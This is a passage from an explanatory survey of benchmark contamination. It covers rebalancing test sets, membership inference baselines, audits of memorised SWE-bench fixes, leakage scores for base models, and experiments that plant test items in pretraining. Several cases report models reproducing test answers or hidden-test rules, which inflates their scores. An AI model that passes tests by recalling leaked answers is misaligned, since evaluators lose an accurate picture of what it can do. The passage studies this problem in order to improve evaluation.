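| English test from templates, scored automatically | 51 | 31 | 26 |
| 100 of those items, judged by people | 53 | 50 | 53 |
| Hand-written test | 54 | 51 | 53 |

ReasonSTL led the best outside model by 20 points on the templated test but by only one point on the hand-written test, which is well within chance for 200 items. The lead also disappeared when human judges scored templated items (middle row). The judges accepted any formula with the right meaning, while the automatic scoring required a close match to the reference. ReasonSTL's advantage was therefore probably in writing formulas in the style of its training data, which is useful to someone who wants that notation but doesn't make the translations more accurate.

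The hand-written test only partly solves the problem of shared templates. The same project produced it, with the same output format and validation checks, so it may still share some conventions with the templated test. But ReasonSTL did at least as well on the hand-written test as on the templated one, so what it learned was not limited to the templates.

Filtering can also bias a new test. Builders often discard questions that a strong model answers correctly, to make the test harder or to remove anything the model has memorised. Suppose models A and B can each answer 60% of the candidate questions, and B can answer 30% of those that A gets wrong. If the builder keeps only the questions A gets wrong, A will score 0% and B 30%, although they did equally well on the full set of candidates. A's drop in score from the old test to the new one would then look like evidence that it had memorised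 much of the old test.

SeedRG's filter is better justified because it rejects only questions that a model can answer without the documents. It may still favour some models. GPT-4o-mini generated the questions, and if it also ran the filter, it would mostly have removed questions that OpenAI's models can answer from memory. On all three benchmarks, the share of questions answerable without documents fell proportionally more for GPT-5 than for Claude, but this is weak evidence because each set has at most 100 questions.

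Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share with wrong answer keys. If 5 of every 100 candidate questions have a wrong key, and the model answers 60% of the other 95 correctly but never agrees with a wrong key, the filter keeps 38 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones. Nearly 12% of the test is then faulty. People should therefore check the questions that strong models miss, as Islam and colleagues did for samples from FLAME. They found a wrong key in only two of 88 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had answered incorrectly.

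## What does rebalancing correct, and what can it distort?

Removing contaminated questions changes a benchmark's mix of topics and difficulty. Popular topics lose the most questions, because more web pages and training items cover them. Easy questions also tend to disappear, since different writers often come up with the same ones. This may be why Lewis and colleagues found that common answers were rarer among questions without overlap.

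An overlap check can also remove more questions with one label than with another. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with the answer "yes" and 1,000 with the answer "no", and the writers produced most of the "no" questions from a few templates. The check might then remove 800 "no" questions but only 200 "yes" questions, leaving 800 "yes" and 200 "no".

A system that always answers "yes" would score 80% on this test. A model that correctly answers 90% of the "yes" questions and 40% of the "no" questions would also score 80%, although it has some ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. If both kinds counted equally, always answering "yes" would score 50% and the model would score 65%.

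### Downsampling and reweighting

Downsampling, one of two ways to make the answers count equally, discards items at random from the larger category. Here the builder would keep all 200 "no" questions and 200 of the "yes" questions, for a test of 400.

Reweighting keeps every item but gives each one in category *k* the weight

w(k) = target share of k / observed share of k

The weight is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for a "yes" question and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for a "no" question. Unequal weights make a score less precise, and the effective sample size measures by how much:

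n_eff = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 640. The reweighted score is about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted questions, more than the 400 that downsampling leaves.

Collecting more "yes" questions hardly helps. Another 100 would raise the effective size only to 655, while 100 more "no" questions would raise it to 873. However many "yes" questions are added, the effective size cannot exceed 800, which is four times the current number of "no" questions.

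Downsampling still has some advantages. The smaller test takes less compute to run, and anyone can score it without knowing about the weights. With reweighting, a wrong answer key for a "no" question, the rarer kind, also distorts the score four times as much as one for a "yes" question.

Both methods work less well when the builder wants to balance several things at once. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, studied models that rely on cues such as gender when guessing a person's occupation. Their source of training data had these numbers of biographies:

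| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 13,064 | 8,105 |
| Paralegals | 173 | 973 |

Downsampling to four equal groups would leave 692 of the 22,315 biographies. Reweighting would give an effective sample size of about 2,280, but each male paralegal would count 75 times as much as each male attorney.

The researchers needed 1,100 biographies per occupation, so an even gender split would have required 550 biographies of male paralegals. They had a language model rewrite some biographies to change the person's gender. Rewriting can leave traces in the text, so they edited equal numbers of attorney and paralegal biographies, which makes the traces less useful as a clue to the occupation.

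### Split first, then rebalance

A builder can also oversample, which means copying items from the rare category. Suppose the builder makes three extra copies of each "no" question, for 800 in all, and then randomly puts 80% of the items in training. By the earlier formula for shared sources, a "no" question in the test has a 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% chance of having a copy in training. Oversampling before the split is one of the preprocessing errors in Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy.

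Splitting by source would keep the copies together, as long as every copy keeps its source identifier. But it could undo the balance, because all the questions from a source go to the same side, and some sources have mostly "yes" answers. The builder should split by source first and then rebalance each side separately.

Deduplication should come before both steps and cover the whole collection. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains what happens if the builder instead removes duplicates within the training set but checks the held-out set only against the training set. If a rare document occurs twice and both copies land in training, one survives, but if both land in the held-out set, both survive. The two sets then differ systematically, even if the original split was random. Wang and colleagues cite work by Meeus and colleagues in which a classifier using only word counts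 could tell such sets apart with an AUROC of up to 0.86.

Rodríguez, Perez and Manrique (2025) built *ESNLIR*, a dataset of Spanish sentence pairs in which a system has to decide whether the second sentence contrasts with the first, restates or specifies it, follows from it as a consequence, or is unrelated. They assigned whole articles to training, validation or testing before rebalancing the labels. Within each part, they then downsampled the other labels to match the one with the fewest pairs.

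Always giving the same label scores only 25% on the test. A classifier based on word counts scored 35%, and the best language model scored 67.6%. The genres remained unbalanced because some collections had far more articles than others.

The labels also differed in difficulty, and equalising their numbers cannot correct for that. Rodríguez and colleagues found the related pairs by searching for phrases such as "however" and "therefore", but made the unrelated pairs by combining sentences from different paragraphs. They expected this to make unrelated pairs easier to recognise, and they were the easiest for the language models.

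A builder can also balance the test and leave the training set as it is. In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about 3D scans of rooms. Eight kinds of question call for something other than a direct answer, such as asking which of two windows the user means or pointing out that an object the user mentions is absent. They put 445 scans in training and 112 in the test. The test has 196 questions of each kind, each paired with an ordinary, answerable question, while the training set has between 337 and 832 of each kind.

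This lets the model learn from all the questions without affecting how much each kind counts in the score. An imbalance of this size would have made little difference to the test scores anyway. If the eight kinds were weighted by their proportions in the training set, the average score would fall from 40.9% to 39.8% for GPT4Scene, the best untrained model, and from 39.1% to 36.9% for SceneCOT, the runner-up.

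### Balanced labels with an unbalanced cue

A test can have equal numbers of each label and still reward a model for ignoring the question. In another experiment by Matton and colleagues, models judged whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Each solution came with a sentence in which the user called it correct, called it incorrect or expressed uncertainty. The researchers fine-tuned six models on data in which the user's opinion usually indicated whether the solution was correct.

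They then made three tests from the same 2,600 solutions, half of them correct, by changing only the opinions. In the matched test, the opinions were as reliable as in training. In the reversed test, they were misleading. In the balanced test, they were unrelated to whether the solution was correct. The table shows the models' average AUROC and how many solutions the user called incorrect.

| Test | Incorrect solutions called incorrect | Correct solutions called incorrect | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, not fine-tuned |
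|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1,235 of 1,300 | 65 of 1,300 | 0.961 | 0.948 |
| Balanced | 650 of 1,300 | 650 of 1,300 | 0.563 | 0.549 |
| Reversed | 65 of 1,300 | 1,235 of 1,300 | 0.062 | 0.113 |

The fine-tuned models mostly follow the user's opinion when checking mathematics. They seem excellent on the matched test but nearly always rank incorrect solutions above correct ones on the reversed test. All three tests use the same solutions, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the results. The models without fine-tuning show almost the same pattern, so a builder cannot avoid the problem just by controlling the learning set.

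A balanced test stops rewarding a shortcut, but a model that uses the shortcut may still score lower than it could without the cue. In the balanced test here, the opinions no longer help the models on average, but they still distract them. When Matton and colleagues showed the fine-tuned models each solution with all three opinions in turn and averaged the predictions, the AUROC rose from 0.563 to 0.700.

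### Telling seen from unseen texts without the model

Imbalance can also mislead researchers trying to detect memorisation. A *membership inference* method is meant to determine whether a model trained on a particular text, for example by measuring how well the model predicts it. To evaluate such a method, researchers need texts the model has seen and texts it has not. If the two sets differ in date or style, the method can score well by detecting that difference.

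*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested this with "blind" classifiers, which don't use the model. The classifiers relied on dates, words or short strings that were more common in one set than the other. On all eight datasets tested, they beat the best published results from methods that did use a model. The table shows the percentage of seen items that each approach identified on four of the datasets, at a given rate of false alarms on unseen items.

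| Dataset | Seen items | Unseen items | False alarms | Best published method | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from after 2023 | 5% | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| arXiv | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Project Gutenberg | Books added before February 2019 | Books added later | 1% | 18.8 | 55.1 |
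| LAION-MI | Images with original captions, mostly English | Images with captions translated into English | 1% | 2.5 | 8.9 |

For WikiMIA, checking only whether a page mentioned a date in 2023 or later identified 52.3% of the seen pages, which beat the best published method. Success on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect memorisation. Braun applies the same lesson to benchmark contamination, where researchers often compare questions from before and after a model's cut-off date.

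The other three datasets show how hard it is to remove such differences. The arXiv papers were only a month apart, but those from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term from a conference template. GPT-4's release and the conference deadline were both in March. However, this difference gave the blind classifier only a tiny advantage, and neither approach identified many papers.

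The Gutenberg dataset includes only books first published between 1850 and 1910, in both its seen and unseen sets. But Project Gutenberg had changed the information at the start of each file, including a link that once ended in ".htm" and later in ".html". Even when Das and colleagues used only the books' text, their classifier identified 16.6% of the seen books with a false-positive rate of 1%.

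LAION-MI had gone further by using captions selected to be hard for a classifier to tell apart. The resulting sets matched well on average, but a few of the original captions contained Russian letters, which were much rarer in the translated ones, or a special kind of space that the translation program could not produce. *FiMMIA* (2025), which reports severe mismatches in most of the newer datasets it examined, rates LAION-MI as mostly unaffected. Its image checks use visual features, so they could easily miss a difference in the captions.

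A blind classifier also needs source-disjoint training and test data. On a dataset of book excerpts, Das and colleagues' classifier reached an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.88 for the best published method. It could have learned authors' names or characters from other excerpts, so they repeated the test with no author in both the classifier's training and test data. Its AUROC fell to 0.803, which is still far above chance but no longer better than the published method.

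### Matching the two sets

Researchers can try to match the seen and unseen sets before testing for memorisation. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, did this for a model that predicts missing values in tables. They removed duplicate rows, divided each table into rows for fine-tuning and rows to hold out, and compared the values to be predicted in the two sets. For categories, they used the total variation distance:

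TVD = ½ × sum of |p(k) − q(k)|

Here *p(k)* and *q(k)* are the shares of category *k* in the two sets. If 80% of the answers are "yes" in one set and 75% in the other, the distance is 0.05. For numbers, the measure was the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The limit for both measures was 0.05, but a table of coffee ratings exceeded it, at 0.056.

These checks cover only the column to be predicted. The Gutenberg sets could have passed a similar check on publication year and still differed in file format. Capano and Böhler's sets are less likely to differ in this way because both come from the same table. Capano and Böhler also tested the model before fine-tuning, when it had seen neither set. If it could already distinguish them, memorisation during fine-tuning was not the reason.

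Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning cut the number of runs that appeared to show memorisation from 241 to 11, out of 530 in which fine-tuning had not ruined the model. However, the uncorrected standard was very weak. A run met it by identifying at least 10% of the seen rows while wrongly flagging 10% of the unseen rows, which guessing would achieve on average. So the drop doesn't show that the two sets were badly mismatched.

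*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched texts more thoroughly. It used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so the researchers knew which texts the model had seen. OLMo 2's developers had kept only web pages above a quality threshold, so the researchers took seen pages from just above it and unseen pages from just below it. An algorithm then chose seen texts that were similar to the unseen texts in length, vocabulary and, where available, date. A blind classifier based on word counts had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every type of text.

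Replacing the matched seen texts with randomly chosen ones changed the AUROC of existing membership inference methods by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, one method's AUROC rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31. A mismatch between seen and unseen texts can therefore hide memorisation or create a false sign of it.

But matching also narrows what a result covers. Shi and colleagues' web pages all have borderline quality, and they had to leave out arXiv papers because no unseen ones passed their check for overlap with the training data. Their blind classifier is also a limited safeguard, because it uses word counts, which the algorithm had already made similar, and it had only 150 web pages from each set.

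Random assignment avoids the need to choose what to match. Wang and colleagues used models whose developers had shuffled the training data and saved checkpoints during training. Each checkpoint had been trained only on the texts before that point in the order, which differed from the later texts only by chance. On one such split, blind classifiers had AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.505, and the membership inference methods did no better, at 0.487 to 0.513. This approach works only when developers publish both the data and their order, which most do not.

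### Balanced tests and natural frequencies

A balanced test can give a poor estimate of how a system will perform in use, where some questions are much more common than others. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, half of the test questions are ordinary ones with direct answers, and half require a different response. On this mix, SceneCOT outscored another model, Chat-Scene, 35.0% to 34.5%.

SceneCOT scored higher than Chat-Scene on the unusual questions (39.1% against 17.5%) but lower on the ordinary ones (30.8% against 51.5%). If 95% of users' questions were ordinary, SceneCOT would score 31.2% overall and Chat-Scene 49.8%.

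The balanced test is still useful because it includes enough unusual questions to measure how well models handle them. A test of the same 3,136-question length with natural frequencies would include only about 157 unusual questions, or 20 of each kind. If the builder of a balanced test publishes a score for each kind of question, anyone who knows how often each kind occurs in their own work can reweight the scores to match.

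## How much of a score can come from test items seen in pretraining?

Even when a benchmark's training and test sources are disjoint, the model may have seen pages from both in pretraining. The usual remedy is to score the system before and after it learns and report only the gain, as Lumer and colleagues did with their research agent. The agent used the same model both times, so its pretraining was the same for both scores.

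The earlier formula for a contaminated score, with its share of seen items *c* and accuracies *a* (unseen) and *m* (seen), shows when this works. With 0 for before learning and 1 for after, the gain is

(1 − c)(a₁ − a₀) + c(m₁ − m₀)

If learning adds the same number of points on seen and unseen test items, having seen some of them in pretraining doesn't change the measured gain. Suppose instead that the model saw 30% of the test in pretraining, and learning raises its accuracy on unseen items from 40% to 50%. If it already recalls the seen items and scores 95% on them before and after learning, the measured gain is 7 points, which is lower than the true gain of 10. But the model may have stored the seen items without making much use of them. If learning the format raises its accuracy on them from 45% to 70%, the measured gain is 14.5 points, and the 4.5 points above the true gain come from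 the items it saw in pretraining.

*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) found signs of this second effect. The researchers continued pretraining two versions of each of four models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies each of GSM8K's test set and MBPP, a test of short Python programs. That version immediately scored higher on those tests, then lost nearly all of its lead. When the researchers next trained both versions on the benchmarks' official training questions, which included no test items, the lead returned, mostly at between 2 and 4 points.

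A gap of that size on GSM8K's 1,319 questions could be due to chance for any one model, but it appeared in nearly every case. A builder who had only the contaminated version would have counted those points as learning, because they barely showed in the score before learning.

After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated versions led only on the tests they had seen. After reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers, they also led on GSM-Plus and HumanEval, though by less. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into general skill. The GSM-Plus result is weak evidence for this because its questions are altered versions of GSM8K's, but HumanEval is better evidence because it is a separate set of programming problems.

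Comparing a model before and after it learns can also miss real progress. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained small models on text that included copies of the test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They then fine-tuned the models on MATH's official training problems. Fine-tuning made models pretrained on fewer than ten copies better at predicting the test solutions, and those pretrained on more than ten copies worse. Most of the fine-tuned models nevertheless improved on versions of the problems with new numbers. The heavily contaminated models were apparently learning something about the task while forgetting the text they had memorised.

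### Fixes that models already knew

A benchmark builder who cannot search a model's pretraining data can still check whether the model reproduces test material that is missing from its prompt. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported such a check on a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task gives the model a bug report and the code from before the project's developers fixed the bug. The model's fix must pass hidden tests. The developers' fix is public, as are the project's later versions and release notes, so a model can learn the answer without training on the benchmark itself.

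OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report did not specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that the project had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

The audit used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, for up to 15 turns each. A judge model rated how much specific information their answers contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given them the information. All three models reproduced the developers' fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

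OpenAI does not give the number of tasks, so the audit provides no estimate of *c*. A model that reproduces a fix under persistent questioning might not use it when solving the task. The 31 solved tasks, 6.2% of the benchmark, are better evidence of use, although GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well.

Faulty tests made this kind of recall more useful. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. One set of tests imports a function by a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails, while a model that remembers the original fix can pass. If all 82 tasks were impossible without such knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement. OpenAI stopped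 reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same audit found fewer and milder cases.

### Tests that models could write out

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) measured recall in four base models, which are models that have had no training after pretraining. The researchers let each model keep writing after it answered a test question, then searched the output for other items from the same test. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options or passage, and the reference answer, with no differences except in case and spacing. They ignored items already in the prompt.

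Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 85.4% of OpenBookQA. Its text of one HumanEval problem included the original's misspelling of "example". The researchers recalculated every model's scores with the leaked items marked wrong and called the result the Anti-Hack score. The table shows averages over 20 benchmarks, and its last column gives the scores if reproducing the question alone counts as a leak.

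| Base model | Reported average | Anti-Hack average | Anti-Hack, question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 74.45 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 76.41 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 71.06 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 60.93 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last under either rule. The small drops for DeepSeek and Hy3 are probably exaggerated. One of the 20 benchmarks, WinoGrande, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that has one sentence in its prompt can write the other without having seen it. The researchers say that these matches are not evidence of leakage but still include them in the averages. Without them, DeepSeek would lose about 1.0 point instead of 1.5, and Hy3 about 0.8 instead of 1.3.

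Marking every leaked item wrong also assumes that the model could not have solved any of them, which is unlikely. The published figures are enough to work out how often ERNIE was right on the items it reproduced and on the rest:

| Benchmark | Items reproduced (%) | Reported score | Anti-Hack score | Correct among reproduced (%) | Correct among the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
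| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92.4 | 86.5 |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76.1 | 50.2 |

If the items that ERNIE did not reproduce were new to it and as hard as the rest, it would score about 50% on an uncontaminated GPQA. Leakage would then have added 9 points, whereas Anti-Hack subtracts 26. The other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on GPQA without reproducing a complete item, so 50% is plausible for ERNIE too. On OpenBookQA, by the same calculation, leakage would have added just over one point. DeepSeek scored 95.8% on that test with no complete matches, so 14.2% is surely far below what ERNIE would score without leakage.

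Undetected leakage has the opposite effect. A model that can write out 85% of a test has probably trained on the whole file, including the remaining 15%. The search would also miss paraphrases and translations.

Comparing HumanEval with HumanEval+ shows how much the search can miss. Both contain the same 164 problems, but HumanEval+ has more tests and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but it reproduced both the question and that version's reference solution for only 6.1%. Its Anti-Hack score is therefore 78.66 on HumanEval+ and 3.66 on HumanEval. Because an Anti-Hack score can be far too low or too high, it is more useful as evidence that a reported score is untrustworthy than as an estimate of the correct score.

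Models can also be exposed to test material after pretraining. In the same study, the researchers searched the reasoning of two finished agents for rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that it could not have learned from the task or its tools, compared with one task for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge identified these cases, so a few may be wrong, but the difference between the versions suggests that something changed in training.

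### Planting test items on purpose

To find out what a model would have scored without leaked test items, researchers train models on data in which they have planted some test items and left out others. An audit of a finished model can't provide that score.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, whose work dates from 2024, trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, kept 10,000 out of training, and inserted others between 4 and 144 times at random places. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as "Chinchilla" after the model that made it popular. It is meant to get the best result from a given amount of computation. These are the percentages of correct answers:

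| Parameters | Not inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Including four copies of the test questions in the training data added about 6 points to the smallest model's score and nearly 16 to the largest model's. A 350-million-parameter model trained on four copies of the questions scored higher on them than a model over four times its size scored on new questions. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy of 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training data.

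The experiment depends on the excluded questions being independent of the planted ones, and in the original benchmarks many were not. Some were near-copies of each other, and others contained the answer to another question. For example, the researchers had to remove 7,386 of the 16,113 questions in PIQA, a test of practical common sense. They then checked the result with a model contaminated so heavily that it scored over 97% on the planted questions. Memorising thousands of test items barely raised its score on the excluded ones, which was 42.2%, compared with 41.9% for a model without planted questions.

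More training data reduces the advantage from seeing test questions in pretraining. A 124-million-parameter model that trained on the questions 12 times had an 18-point advantage on them when its training text totaled twice the Chinchilla amount. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. Many recent models train on ten or more times the Chinchilla amount.

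*The Contamination Paradox*, a 2025 workshop paper, offers an explanation for why leakage can matter much more in some studies than in others. How well a model memorises a test depends on the model's capacity (its number of parameters) and on how much memorising the test helps it predict its training data. Memorising helps less when the test is a smaller share of that data, so the same number of copies has less effect in a larger dataset.

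The same number of test-set copies makes up a smaller share of a larger training run, which matters when comparing experiments. MATH's test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies are about 2% of the training data for the largest model in the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, which has 344 million parameters. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, the amount reported for Llama 3, 100 copies would be less than 0.001%. Adding 100 copies may therefore sharply raise the small model's score but not change the large model's at all, although the large model's greater capacity would make an increase more likely.

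*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this with larger models, of 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Test items were inserted between 0 and 256 times. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. In those trained on 500 billion, accuracy rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every task. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the smaller one at every number of copies.

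### When models forget

It also matters when the test items appear in training. Wei and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised the inserted texts by the end of training if they appeared only in the first quarter. Models memorised more when the texts appeared in the last quarter than when they appeared throughout.

Bordt and colleagues traced this forgetting over time by planting questions during a short early stretch of training and then continuing with clean text. After five more Chinchilla amounts of text, the model did no better on even the questions planted 144 times than on new ones. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million clean tokens instead of using new text, the model kept part of its advantage on the planted questions.

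The researchers also tested OLMo-7B, an open model. Training it on four copies of each of four benchmarks raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 percentage points. After they continued training for 13% of the steps remaining in the original run, 87% of that increase disappeared. The remaining effect was about 2 points on two of the benchmarks and not significant on the other two.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at each training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, the share of an early update that directly remains after later steps is the product of

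(1 − γλ)

over all those steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of what earlier updates contributed, so about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, forgetting was always faster than this. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10%. These are rough estimates, because an early update also influences which later ones follow.

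"Forgotten" here means only that the pretrained model no longer does better on the planted questions. Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated models had also lost nearly all of their advantage, but it returned after further training on clean questions. Bordt and colleagues studied only pretraining, so their results don't show whether the advantage would have returned in their models. Whether it returns is the more relevant question for a benchmark builder, because nearly all models in public use have had further training.

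### Choosing an answer or writing one

Most of these experiments used multiple-choice tests, in which a slight preference for the right option is enough to score a point. To score a point on MATH by memory alone, a model has to reproduce a solution that may be hundreds of tokens long. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 and samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will complete 37% of 100-token solutions but 2% of 400-token ones.

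Schaeffer and colleagues found that memorisation follows a slightly more complicated rule, because a model becomes surer of a memorised text as it goes along. For most of their models, the loss at token *t* (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token) was close to

L(t) = E + A·t^(−α)

The probability of completing a solution of *T* tokens is e raised to minus the sum of these losses. If *E* is clearly above zero, every extra token lowers the probability by at least a fixed factor, so the model almost never completes long solutions. When the pretraining data contains many copies of the test items, *E* is close to zero. If α is also greater than 1, the losses shrink so quickly that their sum stays finite, and the model has a fair chance of reciting solutions of any length.

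Models trained on up to ten copies of the MATH test solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated models, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to near the maximum. In these tests, the models always chose the most likely token. When they instead sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, the score after 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40, because a small chance of error at each step added up over the solution.

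Rewording the problems or changing their numbers also brought scores back to almost zero, which is strong evidence that the models had memorised the text. But uncontaminated models of this size solved at most 0.04% of the reworded problems, so they had little mathematical skill to combine with memorised solutions. Larger models might make better use of test items in their training data, as Yang and colleagues' Llama 2 model did after training on reworded MMLU questions.

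The Hubble models, by contrast, scored no better than chance on MMLU after pretraining on paraphrases of its questions. At least two differences could explain this. First, Yang and colleagues concentrated the reworded questions in a separate round of training, while Wei and colleagues scattered them through 100 billion tokens. Second, the Hubble models trained on that much text may have been unable to handle MMLU's format, since they scored only 25% to 28% on a standard MMLU test without planted questions, where guessing gets 25%.

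Seeing test items in training can even lower a model's score if the test uses a different format. Wei and colleagues planted some WinoGrande items in the training data as multiple-choice questions, then tested the model by having it fill in the blank. Its accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. A low score in one format therefore doesn't prove that a model never saw the items.

### Why clean subsets often show small effects

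Developers who can search their own training data often estimate the effect of contamination by rescoring a model on only the test items with no match in that data. The effects they report tend to be small. For GPT-3 in 2020, Brown and colleagues found little change on most benchmarks. In 2024, the developers of TabuLa-8B, a language model that predicts missing values in tables, also reported only a small effect. The GPT-4 report concluded, as quoted by Bordt and colleagues, that contamination had "very little effect on the reported results". But Llama 3's developers estimated that contamination raised scores by up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag, both tests of common sense.

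Small effects are plausible for models trained on each item only a few times, long before the end of a very large training run. But comparing accuracy on flagged and "clean" items can also show a small difference when the true effect is large. Suppose training on an item raises accuracy on it by 20 points. Suppose also that the training data contained the answers to only half of the flagged items, because the other matches were shared passages, and contained a tenth of the "clean" items in reworded form. The measured difference would then be 20 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 8 points. The effect on the overall score is even smaller if few items are flagged.

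Differences in difficulty can distort the result in either direction. GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on PIQA's clean items than on the whole test, but memorisation may not explain the drop, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar one. Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged items were easier, perhaps because question writers had copied them from web pages. Their smaller model served the same purpose as the reference model in a comparison of old and new tests.

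Comparing two models on the same clean items avoids most of this problem. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used this comparison to check whether a filter for choosing pretraining text had raised scores merely by selecting text that contained the tests. A search for shared runs of 13 words matched fewer than 0.3% of items on nine of twelve tasks. The researchers dropped every matching item and rescored the models trained on filtered and on random text. They also removed overlapping text from the training data. Any difference in difficulty between clean and matching items affects both models, so it should not favour the filter much.

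This rules out copied test items as the main reason for the filter's advantage, at least on the nine tasks with few matches. They conclude that it rules out contamination as the reason, but a filter that selects text for its similarity to a benchmark's vocabulary could also select more paraphrases of the benchmark's questions than random sampling would, and a search for 13-word runs would miss most of them.

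## Can later dates, invented facts or secret tests prevent contamination?

Some benchmark builders try to write questions that a model's training data cannot contain, instead of estimating what the model saw in pretraining. They ask about events after the model's training or about things that never happened, or they keep the questions secret.

### Questions from after the cut-off date

A model's training data should contain no text from after its cut-off date. LiveCodeBench regularly collects new programming problems from sites such as LeetCode. LiveBench covers more subjects, with questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Anyone using such a test can score a model on only the questions that appeared after its cut-off.

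A newly published page can still contain old knowledge. A new contest problem may be a reworked version of one from ten years ago, and a news article usually repeats background from earlier articles. In *AntiLeakBench*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) criticise live benchmarks for not checking whether their new questions require new knowledge. They instead look for facts that have changed.

It uses Wikidata, a public database in which each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lionel Messi, member of sports team, Paris Saint-Germain). Many facts also have start and end dates. A program builds the questions in four steps:

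1. It groups facts that have the same subject and relation, and sorts each group by start date.
2. It keeps a fact if it started after the cut-off and its object differs from the old one. Messi's move to Inter Miami in July 2023 qualifies for any model with an earlier cut-off. A player's return to the club they were at before the cut-off does not, because a model could get it right from old knowledge.
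3. It finds a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the start date and checks that the summary mentions both the subject and the object.
4. It fills in a question template, such as "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?"

The model receives the question together with the article. Harder versions include as many as seven irrelevant articles, or ask questions that link several facts, such as who coaches the team that Messi plays for. No one has to write questions by hand, so the builder can make a new test for each new model. Human annotators checked a sample and found about 97% of the answers correct.

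Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on questions from before and after their cut-offs, and most did worse on the later ones. GPT-4o-mini's scores, for example, were stable until its cut-off in October 2023 and then declined. The researchers conclude that contamination had inflated the earlier scores, because the models could answer from memory without understanding the article.

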